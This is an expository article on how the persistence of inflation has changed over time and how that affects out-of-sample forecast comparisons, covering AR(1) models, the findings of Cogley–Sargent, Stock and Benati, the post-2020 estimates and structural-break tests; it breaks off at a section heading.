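# Changing Autocorrelation in Inflation and the Reliability of Forecast Comparisons

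## Autocorrelation, stationarity and how forecasts are compared

Inflation is the rate at which the general price level changes. Statistical offices measure it as the percentage change, over a month, quarter or year, in an index of the prices of a large basket of goods and services, such as the consumer price index (CPI). Central banks set interest rates partly on the basis of inflation forecasts. Many of these forecasts use autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with its own past values. If quarters of high inflation tend to follow one another, the latest figure helps predict the next.

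The strength of this dependence has varied over the decades, so a forecasting method's past accuracy is an unreliable guide to its future accuracy. A method that relies on strong autocorrelation will do well while it lasts, but may do worse than a simple rule of thumb once it weakens. Two careful studies of the same methods can therefore rank them in opposite orders if they cover different years.

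### Persistence and the half-life of a shock

The simplest model of autocorrelation is the first-order autoregression, or AR(1), which relates a series to its own previous value:

y(t) = μ + φ(y(t−1) − μ) + e(t)

Here y(t) is inflation in quarter t, μ is its long-run average, and e(t) is a shock, the part of the quarter's inflation that past inflation does not predict. Shocks average zero and have standard deviation σ. The coefficient φ is the fraction of last quarter's deviation from the average that carries over into this quarter. After k quarters the fraction is φ^k, which is also the autocorrelation between inflation in quarters k apart.

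Economists call φ the persistence of the series because it measures how slowly the series returns to its average after a shock. The half-life, the time a shock takes to shrink by half, is easier to interpret. *Quantitative methods in finance* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) defines it as the h that solves φ^h = 0.5, so h = ln 0.5 / ln φ. The half-life is 6.6 quarters when φ = 0.9 but only 0.6 quarters when φ = 0.3, in which case 70% of a shock has vanished by the next quarter.

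The value of φ matters a great deal to a forecaster. The AR(1) forecast for h quarters ahead is μ + φ^h(y(t) − μ), where μ is average inflation and y(t) is the current rate. If average inflation is 2% and the current rate is 6%, the forecast for one year ahead is 4.6% when φ = 0.9 and 2.0% when φ = 0.3.

Inflation often depends on more than one past quarter, so economists add further lags and usually measure persistence as the sum of the lag coefficients. De Michelis, Lofstrom and colleagues (2024) related core inflation (which leaves out energy and, in most countries, food) to its two previous quarters in the Federal Reserve staff note *Has the Inflation Process Become More Persistent?*, controlling for economic slack, energy prices and supply disruptions. If the sum is near 0, above-target inflation is a poor signal of future inflation, while if it is near 1, above-target inflation will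 last for some time without any new shock. Across five advanced economies, they estimated a sum of 0.33 for the period before 2021 and an increase of 0.31 from then on.

A single number cannot fully describe persistence. Paya, Duarte and Holden (2006), in *On the relationship between inflation persistence and temporal aggregation*, point out that two series can have the same sum of autoregressive coefficients and still recover from a shock along quite different paths, one losing most of the effect at once and the other only later. With several lags there is also no simple formula for the half-life, so economists have to trace the effect of a shock period by period.

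### Two meanings of "non-stationary"

A series is stationary if its mean, variance and autocorrelation stay the same over time. Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing* notes that such a series is relatively easy to predict because its statistical properties will be the same in the future as in the past. An AR(1) with constant μ, φ and σ is stationary when φ lies between −1 and 1. However, economists who describe inflation as non-stationary may mean either of two different things.

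One form of nonstationarity is a unit root, the case φ = 1. The equation then reduces to y(t) = y(t−1) + e(t), a random walk. Shocks never die out, and the series has no fixed average to return to. The best forecast at any horizon is the latest value, and the variance of the forecast error grows in proportion to the horizon. The series is nonstationary even though its parameters are constant, with φ equal to 1 in every decade. The standard remedy is differencing, which means modelling the change from one period to the next. OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, explains that the changes in a random walk are pure noise and therefore stationary.

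The other meaning is that the parameters change. For example, φ might be 0.9 up to some date and 0.3 afterwards. Inflation returns to its average in both periods, so neither has a unit root, but the autocorrelation differs between them. Differencing does not remove this change, because the first autocorrelation of the quarterly changes in an AR(1) is −(1 − φ)/2, which would move from −0.05 to −0.35 at the same date. A lasting change in a model's parameters at some date is a structural break. Parameters can also drift gradually, and the two kinds of non-stationarity can occur together. *Inference in a Stationary/Nonstationary Autoregressive Time-Varying-Parameter Model* (2024) presents a method that lets φ move over time, including to values close to 1. Its estimates of φ for US monthly inflation trend upward between 2000 and 2022.

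In a finite sample, a shift in the mean is easy to mistake for persistence. For example, a series might average 2% for ten years and 6% for the next ten, with shocks that have a standard deviation of one percentage point and last only one quarter. Over the full twenty years, the shift in the mean contributes a variance of 4 and the shocks a variance of 1, so the first autocorrelation is close to 4/5. A single AR(1) fitted to the whole sample would therefore show high persistence even though the shocks have none. Paya and colleagues checked US inflation for this effect by restricting their sample to 1983–2005, which other researchers regard as a single regime, and estimated persistence fell on every measure they used. Halunga, Osborn and Sensier (2008), in *Do breaks matter when testing the order of integration?*, likewise found that breaks in the mean affect tests of whether inflation has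 a unit root.

### Changes in the mean, in persistence and in the size of shocks

Any of the AR(1)'s three parameters can change, and the effect on a forecaster who misses the change depends on which one it is. If μ changes, forecasts keep returning to the old average, and the errors tend to have the same sign. If φ changes, forecasts return to the average too slowly or too quickly, and the direction of the error depends on whether inflation is above or below its average. If only σ changes, the best forecast stays the same, but every forecaster's errors grow or shrink.

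Changes in different parameters can have similar effects on the data. The variance of an AR(1) is σ²/(1 − φ²), which is 5.3σ² at φ = 0.9 and 1.1σ² at φ = 0.3, so a fall in persistence alone would make inflation much less variable even if the shocks stayed the same size. To separate these effects, Bataa, Osborn and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying changes in mean, seasonality, persistence and volatility*, applied a procedure that isolates each component of monthly inflation in the G7 countries and the euro area. They found breaks in the mean and the seasonal pattern everywhere and, after allowing for those breaks, generally found changes in persistence too. In the working-paper version, Bataa, Osborn and colleagues (2008) reported that going back and forth between the components revealed more breaks in persistence and fewer in volatility than the usual practice of examining them one after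 another.

### Quarterly and year-on-year rates

Measured persistence also depends on how inflation is calculated. Economists often annualise a short-period rate, which means expressing it as the yearly rate that would result if it continued for twelve months. In the National Bank of Belgium's example, a monthly rise of about 0.165% corresponds to 2% a year. The year-on-year rate, which most headlines use, compares prices with those of the same period a year before. It is very nearly the average of the last four annualised quarterly rates.

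US figures in the Economic Policy Institute's *Inflation report 2022* show how consecutive year-on-year inflation rates overlap. The annualised quarterly rates for 2017 were 2.4, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.6%, which average 1.9%, the year-on-year rate in the fourth quarter. In the first quarter of 2018, a rate of 2.9% replaced the 2.4%, and the year-on-year rate rose to 2.0%. Both year-on-year rates include the other three quarters.

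The overlap between consecutive year-on-year rates creates autocorrelation by itself. Suppose quarterly rates are uncorrelated and have variance s². The year-on-year rate, as the average of four of them, has variance 4s²/16. Two consecutive year-on-year rates share three quarters, so their covariance is 3s²/16 and their correlation is 0.75. The correlation falls to 0.5 at a lag of two quarters, 0.25 at three and zero at four. With uncorrelated monthly rates, the first autocorrelation of the year-on-year rate is 11/12, or 0.92.

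Hassler and Demetrescu (2005), in *Spurious Persistence and Unit Roots due to Seasonal Differencing*, demonstrated the effect in theory, in simulations and in price data from seven European economies, where annual growth rates showed much more autocorrelation and stronger evidence of a unit root than quarterly ones. Arlt (2024), in *The Annual Inflation Rate and Inflation Targeting*, ran standard unit-root tests on the annual inflation rates of fourteen countries and the European Union. The tests rejected a unit root only for Norway, although Arlt had found the monthly rates stationary. Those samples include the inflation surge of 2021–22, but Arlt reports that shorter samples mostly give the same result.

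Even without overlap, an estimate of persistence means little unless the reader knows the length of the period over which inflation is measured. For US consumer prices from 1947 to 2005, Paya and colleagues estimated a sum of coefficients of 0.86 in monthly data, 0.85 in quarterly data and 0.75 in annual data. The total effect of a one-point shock on this and all later periods is 1/(1 − sum), or about 7 months, 7 quarters and 4 years respectively. The effect is therefore larger in data with longer periods, although the sums are similar or lower.

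### Comparing forecasts on past data

An out-of-sample comparison tests models as if the researcher were forecasting at each past date. The researcher picks a starting point, fits each model only to earlier data, forecasts the next period and records the error. They then move the starting point forward one period and repeat these steps until the end of the sample. The data used for each fit make up the estimation window. An expanding window includes all past data, while a rolling window includes only a fixed length of recent data. The comparison usually includes a naive benchmark, a simple forecast that a model ought to beat. For example, *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) compares an AR(1) for euro area inflation with a constant 2% (the central bank's target) and a rolling average.

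Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, adds that because statistical offices revise many macroeconomic series, a faithful imitation of real-time forecasting has to use the figures as they stood at each date. Researchers often neglect this condition.

Researchers score forecasts with a loss, a number that grows with the size of the error. The usual choice is the squared error, which gives a two-point error four times the loss of a one-point error. The loss differential is the loss of one forecast minus the loss of the other for the same date. The invented example below compares forecasts from an AR(1) with μ = 2 and φ = 0.5 to a constant forecast of 2%. Inflation was 3% in the period before date 1, and the coefficients stay fixed to keep the arithmetic short.

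| Date | Inflation (%) | AR(1) forecast | Constant forecast | AR(1) squared error | Constant squared error | Loss differential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.25 | 1.00 | +1.25 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.25 | 1.00 | +1.25 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 6.25 | 9.00 | −2.75 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 4.00 | −3.75 |
| Average | | | | 2.75 | 3.75 | −1.00 |

A negative differential favours the autoregression, which does better by one point on average. But it did worse at dates 1 and 2, when inflation jumped across 2%, and better at dates 3 and 4, when inflation stayed on the same side.

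The ranking of two forecasts can also reverse depending on whether they predict the quarterly or the year-on-year inflation rate. When quarterly rates are again uncorrelated with variance s², a no-change forecast, which repeats the latest value, has an expected squared error of 2s² for next quarter's quarterly rate, compared with s² for a constant forecast equal to the true average. For next quarter's year-on-year rate, the no-change forecast has the smaller error, s²/8 compared with s²/4, because it already includes three of the four quarters that make up the outcome.

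A forecast can have the lower average error in a particular sample by luck. Diebold imagines a survey of forecasters with a mean squared error of 1.80 for US inflation and a forecast from bond prices with 1.92. One of the two had to come out ahead, so the survey may be "truly superior or merely lucky". Diebold and Roberto Mariano devised a widely used test that divides the average loss differential by its estimated standard error. It requires the expected differential to be the same at every date, and the covariance between differentials at two dates to depend only on how far apart the dates are. Diebold concedes that these conditions never hold exactly but considers them a good approximation in many cases, because forecasters try to remove any predictable pattern from their errors. He adds that researchers can check by plotting the differential. In *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy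 in Possibly Unstable Environments*, Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024) address the case in which the expected differential varies over time.

Inflation may be such a case. In *Is the Inflation Process in Advanced Economies Different After the Pandemic?*, de Soyres, Pradhan and Saijid (2026) used data from 2000 to 2019 to relate core inflation in four advanced economies to the share of price categories that were falling, then applied that relationship to later years. Inflation has stayed above the predicted level, even after the 2021–22 surge subsided. They caution that more data are needed to tell whether the change will last.

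An average over past dates is informative about the future only if future dates resemble past ones, or at least come in a similar mixture. In the table, the constant forecast was better by 1.25 at each of the first two dates, and the autoregression was better by an average of 3.25 at the last two. The autoregression does better overall if dates like the last two make up more than about 28% of all dates. They made up half of the sample, and someone choosing a forecast for the next five years has to judge whether that share will hold.

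## How the persistence of inflation has changed since the 1960s

Economists largely agree that US inflation was low in the early 1960s, climbed through the 1970s, fell steeply after 1980 and then stayed low until 2021, but they disagree about whether its persistence rose and fell too. If it did, a model fitted to the 1970s would have forecast too slow a return to the average in the 1990s. If persistence was high all along, the same model would still have been roughly right.

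### Rising and falling persistence in the United States

Cogley and Sargent (2002), in *Evolving Post-World War II U.S. Inflation Dynamics*, fitted a vector autoregression (VAR) to US inflation, unemployment and the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation). In a VAR, each variable depends on past values of all the variables. Unusually, they let every coefficient change each quarter by a small random step. They excluded coefficients that would make inflation explode, because a central bank that dislikes variable inflation would not let that happen. Their method is Bayesian, so it combines the data with a prior, a probability distribution describing which coefficients they considered plausible before seeing the data.

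Their model has three variables and several lags, so no single coefficient measures persistence. They used the spectrum of inflation, which shows how much of its variance comes from fluctuations of each speed. A persistent series has most of its variance in slow fluctuations, so its spectrum is high at frequency zero, the slow end of the scale. They used this height to measure persistence.

By this measure, inflation was weakly persistent in the 1960s and 1990s and strongly persistent in the late 1970s. Persistence peaked in 1979–80, as did the estimated long-run rate at which inflation would eventually settle, which reached about 8%. The correlation between the two was 0.915.

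Cogley and Sargent estimated that between 1965 and 1979 uncertainty about inflation in the next quarter fell while uncertainty about inflation in the distant future rose. This can happen in an AR(1) when persistence (φ) rises and the standard deviation of the shocks (σ) falls. If φ rises from 0.3 to 0.9 and σ falls from 1 to 0.8, the variance of the forecast error falls from 1 to 0.64 for the next quarter but rises from 1.1 to 3.4 for the distant future.

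### Larger shocks or more persistent ones

Cogley and Sargent's model held the variance of the shocks constant. In comments published with their paper, the economists Christopher Sims and James Stock both objected that this could make a change in the size of shocks look like a change in persistence. For an AR(1), the spectrum at frequency zero is σ²/(2π(1 − φ)²). Doubling σ quadruples this figure, and so does raising φ from 0.8 to 0.9. If a model holds σ constant, only a change in φ can account for a change in the spectrum at frequency zero.

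Inflation was low and quiet in the 1960s and 1990s, and high and volatile in between. Stock writes in his *Comment* that under a measure of this kind, "quiescence becomes low persistence, and volatility becomes high persistence".

Sims also objected that the estimate for each date used only the data up to that date. Such estimates move as data accumulate, even if the economy has not changed. He further objected that the prior favoured low persistence, because it ruled out even mildly explosive coefficients and was centred on a least-squares estimate, which tends to be too low when true persistence is near a unit root.

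### Why short samples understate persistence

Least squares, the standard way to fit an autoregression, underestimates φ on average in short samples. A persistent series can spend most of a short sample on one side of its true average. The sample average is then closer to the data than the true average is, so the series seems to return to its average sooner than it does. For an AR(1) fitted to T observations, the bias is approximately −(1 + 3φ)/T. With φ = 0.9 and 48 quarters of data, the bias is about −0.08, so the typical estimate is 0.82 and the implied half-life of a shock is 3.6 quarters instead of 6.6.

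The bias can make persistence appear to fall when a researcher divides a sample. If φ is 0.9 throughout 160 quarters, least squares gives about 0.88 on average for the whole sample but 0.85 for each half. Comparing a long early sample with a short recent one has the same effect, because the bias is larger in the shorter sample.

A median-unbiased estimate corrects for this. For each of a range of candidate values of φ, the researcher simulates many artificial series as long as the real one and computes the least-squares estimate (or a test statistic) for each series. The median-unbiased estimate is the candidate for which the result from the real data equals the median of the simulated results. It is as likely to be too high as too low. The candidates for which the real result falls between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the simulated results form a 90% confidence interval.

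Stock used such estimates to argue that US inflation persistence had been high and roughly constant for forty years. He fitted autoregressions with four lags to quarterly inflation in the GDP deflator, a price index for everything the economy produces, from 1959 to 2000. He measured persistence by the largest root, the factor by which a shock's effect is eventually multiplied each quarter. The largest root is φ in an AR(1), and it equals 1 when there is a unit root.

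The 90% interval contained a unit root in every 12-year rolling window except those ending near 1994. The persistence estimate was above 1 almost as often as below. It exceeded 1 for windows ending in 1972–76 and 1997–2000, although Cogley and Sargent's model showed low persistence in the later period. The correlation between average inflation in a window and estimated persistence was 0.035. Stock also tested whether the coefficients had changed at some date and could not reject stability at the 10% level. With CPI inflation and other choices of lags, the test could detect a change in 1981 at the 10% level but not at the 5% level.

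The rolling estimates are weaker evidence for constant high persistence than they look. Stock calls them quite noisy, since each uses only 48 observations. A least-squares estimate of 0.8 from 48 quarters has a standard error of about 0.09, which puts it 2.3 standard errors below 1. Least-squares estimates are biased downwards under a unit root, so rejecting one at the 5% level requires an estimate about 2.9 standard errors below 1. If the true φ were 0.8, which implies a half-life of three quarters, the interval would therefore usually still include a unit root. The intervals rule out very low persistence in most windows, but persistence could still have changed substantially.

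The largest root can also be a poor measure of a shock's total effect over time. Suppose one series has roots of 0.9 and 0.5, and another has roots of 0.9 and −0.5. The sums of their autoregressive coefficients are 0.95 and 0.85, so the total effect of a one-point shock is 20 points in the first series and 6.7 in the second. For this reason, most later studies report the sum of the coefficients.

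### Letting the coefficients and the shocks both change

Cogley and Sargent accepted much of the criticism and rebuilt the model in *Drifts and Volatilities* (2003). They used quarterly CPI inflation, unemployment and the Treasury bill rate from 1948 to 2000, and let the variance of the shocks drift along with the coefficients. They now used the whole sample to form each date's estimate. They also divided the spectrum by the variance of inflation, which removes the direct effect of shock size. For an AR(1), the new measure is (1 + φ)/(2π(1 − φ)). It is 0.16 for a series with no autocorrelation, about 2 when φ = 0.85 and about 10 when φ = 0.97.

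Sims and Stock were right that the shocks had changed in size. The standard deviations of the shocks to inflation and the interest rate spiked between 1979 and 1981 and returned to 1960s levels within a few years. But most of the earlier evidence for changing persistence held up. The new measure of persistence climbed in the late 1960s, stayed high through the 1970s and fell sharply after 1980. Inflation had almost no autocorrelation in the early 1960s and little in the mid-1990s.

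For the 1970s, the measure of persistence was somewhere between 2 and 10, which corresponds to AR(1) coefficients from 0.85 to 0.97. This is a wide range for a forecaster, because the half-life of a shock is about four quarters at the low end and 23 at the high end. It is much clearer that persistence had risen since the early 1960s than how high it had risen.

One possible objection to the prior was that it excluded unstable coefficients, which forced the model to explain persistent inflation through shifts in the mean and so exaggerated the drift. Cogley and Sargent estimated the model without this restriction for each of the six possible orderings of the variables, and the coefficients drifted more in five of them. This result counters that objection, but it does not address Stock's complaint that the prior pushes the estimated level of persistence below its true value. The prior for the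 initial coefficients was also still centred on least-squares estimates, this time from 1948–58.

Stock had drawn on early results by Frederic Pivetta and Ricardo Reis, who compared his method with the Bayesian one. In their final version, published in 2007, they could not reject the hypothesis that US inflation persistence had stayed high and constant, and this held for several inflation series and measures of persistence. Beechey and Österholm, in *The Rise and Fall of U.S. Inflation Persistence*, instead estimated that persistence fell substantially from its 1970s high while Paul Volcker and Alan Greenspan led the Federal Reserve, between 1979 and 2006. They used a model with a single time-varying autoregressive coefficient and about fifty years of US data.

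Researchers who think inflation persistence has been constant can argue that data up to 2000 do not rule this out, and that the first evidence against it did not separate changes in persistence from changes in volatility. But they cannot argue that the data rule out a change. When Cogley and Sargent simulated data from their own model, all but one of the usual tests for changing coefficients seldom detected the drift, and the remaining test rejected constant coefficients in the real data. Researchers who think persistence has changed can argue that a change is still the best single description when both the coefficients and the volatility of the shocks can vary, though its size depends on the prior.

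### A moving average

The two sides also treat average inflation differently. In Cogley and Sargent's model, the long-run rate can change over time, and it rises from around 1.5% in the early 1960s to about 8% in the late 1970s before settling between 2.5% and 3.5%. An autoregression fitted to a 12-year window has a single average for the whole window, so a shift in the average within the window counts as persistence.

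The size of this effect can be calculated for uncorrelated noise of variance σ² around a mean that changes once by δ points. If a fraction w of the sample comes after the change, the shift adds M = w(1 − w)δ² to the variance, and the first autocorrelation is approximately M/(M + σ²). In the earlier example, the mean moved by four points halfway through the sample and σ² = 1, so M is 4 and the autocorrelation is about 0.8.

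Adding lags to the model makes the problem worse by moving the estimate closer to a unit root. A regression on k lags gives a sum of coefficients of kM/(kM + σ²), because each lag provides another noisy reading of the current mean. In the same example, the sum is 0.80 with one lag, 0.89 with two and 0.94 with four. Subtracting the right mean from each half of the sample brings the sum back to zero, but this requires knowing when the mean changed.

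A gradual rise in the mean has a similar effect. If the mean climbs steadily from 2% to 8% over a 12-year window, M is 3, and the coefficients of a four-lag regression fitted to pure noise around that mean sum to about 0.92. This could explain much of the high persistence that Stock found in windows covering the 1970s. It does less to explain his estimates above 1 for windows ending in 1997–2000, because Cogley and Sargent put the long-run rate between 2.25% and 3.25% from the mid-1980s on. If the mean falls steadily by one point over 12 years, M is only 0.08, and the sum is 0.25 with a noise variance of 1 or 0.57 with a variance of a quarter.

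Whether a moving mean distorts an estimate of persistence depends on what the estimate is for. If the long-run rate changes in random steps that are permanent, inflation has a unit root, even though most of the quarterly variation is short-lived. Stock and Mark Watson later built a forecasting model on this distinction between permanent and transitory shocks. A forecaster needs to know whether a recent rise in inflation is permanent or transitory, and cannot tell from a single persistence coefficient for the whole series.

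Evidence for the euro area points towards stable persistence. In *Has Euro-Area Inflation Persistence Changed Over Time?* (2005), Gerard O'Reilly and Karl Whelan estimated a sum of coefficients close to 1 for the period since 1970 and could not reject the hypothesis that it had stayed the same. Inflation in the region fell by several points between the early 1980s and the late 1990s, so the change in the mean may explain part of that high estimate. Bataa and colleagues, by contrast, generally found changes in persistence after allowing for breaks in the mean.

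### Persistence under different monetary regimes

In *Investigating Inflation Persistence Across Monetary Regimes*, Benati divided history at the dates when countries changed their monetary arrangements, instead of letting coefficients drift or searching for dates of change. For most countries and periods, these dates come from the historical record, not the inflation data, so he could not choose them to produce a large contrast. The division also allows average inflation to differ between regimes.

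Benati fitted an autoregression with up to six lags to quarterly inflation in each regime and reported median-unbiased estimates of the sum of the lag coefficients. To compute each estimate, he tried candidate values in steps of 0.01, up to three standard errors either side of the least-squares estimate, and simulated 1,999 series per candidate.

The contrast is largest in the United Kingdom. Under the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates, the sum was between 0.44 and 0.56. Between June 1972, when the pound began to float, and October 1992, when the country adopted inflation targeting (a public commitment to a numerical inflation rate), it was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the price index. The upper limits of the intervals for that period ranged from 0.98 to 1.04. Under inflation targeting, in data to the end of 2005, the estimates were negative for all three price indices and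 statistically indistinguishable from no autocorrelation.

Canada, Sweden and New Zealand followed a similar course. Persistence was very high between the collapse of Bretton Woods and the start of inflation targeting, then nearly disappeared. The Swedish point estimates for the earlier period were lower. Some estimates are very imprecise. For example, the interval for Swedish consumer prices under targeting still includes a unit root. In a later version of the study, Benati added the euro area, France, Germany and Italy under monetary union, and Switzerland under its new monetary regime, and reported similar results. This is compatible with O'Reilly and Whelan's finding of stability because most of their sample predates monetary union, which began in 1999.

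For the United States, Benati obtained sums between −0.06 and 0.24 when the dollar was tied to gold or silver, and between 0.49 and 0.77 between the world wars. U.S. inflation was the most persistent in the country's history during the Great Inflation, which ended with Volcker's tightening in the early 1980s. Tests did not reject a unit root for four of five price series from that period.

The nineteenth-century estimates of persistence are probably too low. If a statistician records the price level too high in one period and correctly in the next, measured inflation is too high and then too low, which produces negative autocorrelation. Benati acknowledged the problem but saw no way to gauge its size. Gerlach and Stuart, in *Have We Under-Estimated Inflation Persistence Before WW1?*, corrected for such errors in data for the United States and 14 other economies from 1842 to 1913, and found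 that the correction roughly doubled estimated persistence. Doubling Benati's highest estimate for the metallic standards would still leave it below 0.5, well short of the near-unit-root behaviour of the 1970s.

The modern estimates have two limitations. The inflation-targeting samples cover only ten to fifteen years, although median-unbiased estimation removes most of the resulting bias. Splitting the data into regimes accounts for a shift in mean inflation only if the shift happens between regimes. UK inflation fell from above 20% in 1975 to below 5% by 1986, within a single regime, so part of the 0.88–0.91 estimate may reflect the fall in the mean.

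Benati concluded that high persistence is not a fixed feature of the economy. A credible commitment to stable prices may remove it, because firms and workers no longer need to look at past inflation when they set prices and wages. Forecasters would then have reason to expect that persistence could return if people lost confidence in that commitment.

### The years since 2020

By 2019, persistence in the large advanced economies was low to moderate. For the five economies together, De Michelis and colleagues estimated a sum of 0.33 before 2021 (confidence interval 0.26 to 0.40) and a later increase of 0.31 (0.25 to 0.37). The table gives their estimates of the sum for each economy over 2000–2019 and 2004–2023, with the upper end of the confidence interval for the earlier sample.

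| Economy | 2000–2019 | Upper end of interval, 2000–2019 | 2004–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −0.11 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Canada | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Euro area | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| United Kingdom | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Japan | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The sum rose in all five economies, but by very different amounts. The later estimate is far above the earlier interval for the United States, but only reaches the upper end of it for Japan. De Michelis and colleagues acknowledge that the increase is not always statistically significant for individual countries, and rely on all five having moved in the same direction. This is weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because the same global disruptions hit every economy at once.

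The two samples share the years 2004 to 2019. The later one drops 2000–2003 and adds 2020–2023. The equation includes a separate dummy variable for each quarter of 2020, which stops those quarters from influencing the coefficients, so the increase in effect comes from the twelve quarters from 2021 to 2023. The sum for 2004–2023 averages those quarters with a long period of low persistence, so it does not describe either period.

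Small-sample bias cannot explain the increase. With 80 quarters of data, it lowers the estimated sum by about 0.03 when the true sum is 0.6 and by about 0.01 when the true sum is near zero, so correcting for it would make the increase slightly larger.

A shift in the mean is a more serious alternative explanation. Suppose inflation is pure noise with variance 1 around an average that rises by 2.5 points for the last 12 of 80 quarters. A regression with two lags would give coefficients that sum to about 0.61, close to the US estimate, even though the shocks have no persistence. The estimate for the five economies together has a related weakness, because the equation lets the lag coefficients change in 2021 but keeps the constant the same. With an average of 2% and a sum of 0.33, the constant is 1.34. If the average then rose to 4% while true persistence stayed the same, the equation could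 reproduce the new average only with a sum of (4 − 1.34)/4 = 0.67, close to the 0.64 implied by the paper's figures.

The controls for economic slack, energy prices and supply disruptions should absorb part of any such shift. De Michelis and colleagues note that the rise in persistence would be larger without the controls for energy and supply, which suggests that large and lasting shocks inflate the estimate. It is hard to tell from twelve quarters whether these controls remove the whole effect.

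Whether φ or average inflation has risen matters for forecasts beyond about a year. Suppose inflation was three points above a 2% average at the end of 2022. If φ had risen to 0.64 and the average was still 2%, only about 0.1 points of the gap would remain after two years. If the average had risen to 3%, inflation would settle there instead of at 2%. A φ of 0.64 alone would not keep core inflation above its predicted level for as long as de Soyres and colleagues found, so their result suggests a higher average or new shocks.

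Higher persistence also changes how a forecaster should treat the next shock. De Michelis and colleagues used a model of the euro area to simulate an ordinary adverse supply shock in the second quarter of 2024. Simulated core inflation in the third quarter of 2025 was 2.7% with the earlier degree of persistence and 3.6% with persistence raised by the amount they had estimated.

The energy shock of 2026 offers a real test of this kind, but there is little evidence so far. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) attributed part of the disinflation before the shock to falling energy prices and judged that underlying price pressures had been more persistent. *Is Inflation Stuck In A Higher Gear For Good?*, a commentary on the economics blog econjared, relays the argument that price pressures were already accelerating again before the US–Israeli attack on Iran disrupted energy supplies. It adds that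 the pandemic, the war in Ukraine, tariffs and now Iran each offer a separate explanation for high inflation, but that together they no longer look like bad luck.

A run of unrelated shocks in the same direction produces high inflation for several years even when each one fades quickly, and an autoregression fitted to those years would show high persistence. To distinguish such a run from shocks with lasting effects, a forecaster would need to see what happens to core inflation once energy prices stop rising. This takes time because energy costs reach other prices with a delay. De Michelis and colleagues allow for four quarters of lagged energy prices in their equation, so a forecaster can learn little from the first quarters after the shock about whether its effects will last.

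## Testing whether dependence has changed, and when

Two estimates of persistence from different periods will differ even if nothing has changed, because each comes from a limited number of observations. A test for a structural break compares the difference with what chance alone would produce. The tests differ mainly in what the analyst has to know in advance, such as the date of the change or the number of changes.

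### A known date

The economist Gregory Chow proposed the basic test in 1960. The analyst chooses a date for a reason outside the data, such as the adoption of an inflation target, and fits the model three times: to the whole sample, to the observations before the date and to those after it. Two separate fits always leave smaller errors than one common fit. The test statistic measures whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain:

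F = [(S − S₁ − S₂)/k] / [(S₁ + S₂)/(T − 2k)]

S is the sum of squared errors from the whole sample, S₁ and S₂ are the sums from the two parts, T is the number of observations and k is the number of coefficients. An AR(1) has two coefficients, φ and an intercept equal to μ(1 − φ). Suppose S = 130, S₁ = 60, S₂ = 62 and T = 120 quarters. Then F is 3.8, above the 5% critical value of about 3.1, so the analyst rejects the hypothesis that the coefficients are constant.

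This rejection does not show which coefficient changed. The intercept depends on φ, so if average inflation stays at 2% and φ falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the intercept rises from 0.6 to 1.0. An analyst interested only in persistence should test only φ and let the intercept differ between the periods, so that a shift in average inflation at the chosen date is not mistaken for a change in persistence.

The test often misses real changes. The standard error of an estimate of φ from n observations is approximately √((1 − φ²)/n). With 60 quarters on each side of the date, it is 0.092 when φ = 0.7 and 0.112 when φ = 0.5, so the standard error of the difference is 0.145. A fall from 0.7 to 0.5 nearly halves the half-life of a shock, from 1.9 quarters to 1.0, but is only 1.4 standard errors. A 5% test detects a change only when the estimated difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which would happen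 about 28% of the time. Detecting this fall 80% of the time would take about 247 quarters on each side, or more than 60 years. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 is 4.4 standard errors, and the test would detect it about 99% of the time with 60 quarters on each side.

A failure to reject is therefore weak evidence against any but a very large change in persistence. A rejection is also unreliable if the analyst chose the date after looking at the data, because analysts tend to pick the date where the two parts of the sample differ most.

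### An unknown date

In 1960 Richard Quandt suggested computing the Chow statistic at every candidate break date and taking the largest value. Econometricians call this the sup-F test. Analysts usually leave out candidate dates in the first and last 15% of the sample, where a break would leave very few observations on one side.

The largest of many test statistics tends to be large even when nothing has changed, so the usual critical values are too low. In 1993 Donald Andrews derived the distribution of this maximum for large samples. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, recomputed the critical values with ten times as many simulations and corrected an error for models with eight coefficients. The table gives 5% critical values for k × F, the scale Andrews used, alongside the standard values for a date fixed in advance.

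| Dates searched | One coefficient | Two coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| One date, fixed in advance | 3.84 | 5.99 |
| Middle 2% of the sample | 4.60 | 6.99 |
| Middle 40% | 7.47 | 10.34 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 | 11.72 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 | 12.80 |

In the example above, k × F is 7.6. This is significant if the analyst named the date beforehand, but not if the date came from a search of the middle 70% of the sample. An analyst who searched that range for a change in one coefficient but used 3.84, the critical value for a date named beforehand, would find a break roughly 40% of the time in data without one. The correct critical value is 8.68, about the same as for 16 independent tests. A sample of 120 quarters has 84 candidate dates, but they are equivalent to far fewer independent tests because neighbouring dates split the data in almost the same way.

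Searching for the break date also reduces power. The threshold of 8.68 corresponds to 2.9 standard errors. If φ fell from 0.7 to 0.5, the statistic at the true date would exceed this threshold only about 6% of the time. Including the other candidate dates raises the chance of detection somewhat, but it remains below the 28% for a known date.

Tests that use Andrews's critical values can also reject too often when inflation is very persistent. Casini and Perron (2018), in their survey *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, report that strong autocorrelation distorts the size of these tests. *Testing Parameter Stability* reaches the same conclusion for the sup-F test in models that include past values of the series, and recommends simulated critical values instead.

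The date with the largest statistic is also the estimate of when the change happened. Longer samples give more precise estimates of the coefficients on either side of the break but not of its date, because only observations close to the break help locate it. Casini and Perron note that the standard confidence intervals for the date are too narrow when the break is small. An alternative method has more accurate coverage, but its intervals can span the whole sample. A published break date for a moderate change in persistence may therefore be off by years.

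### Several breaks

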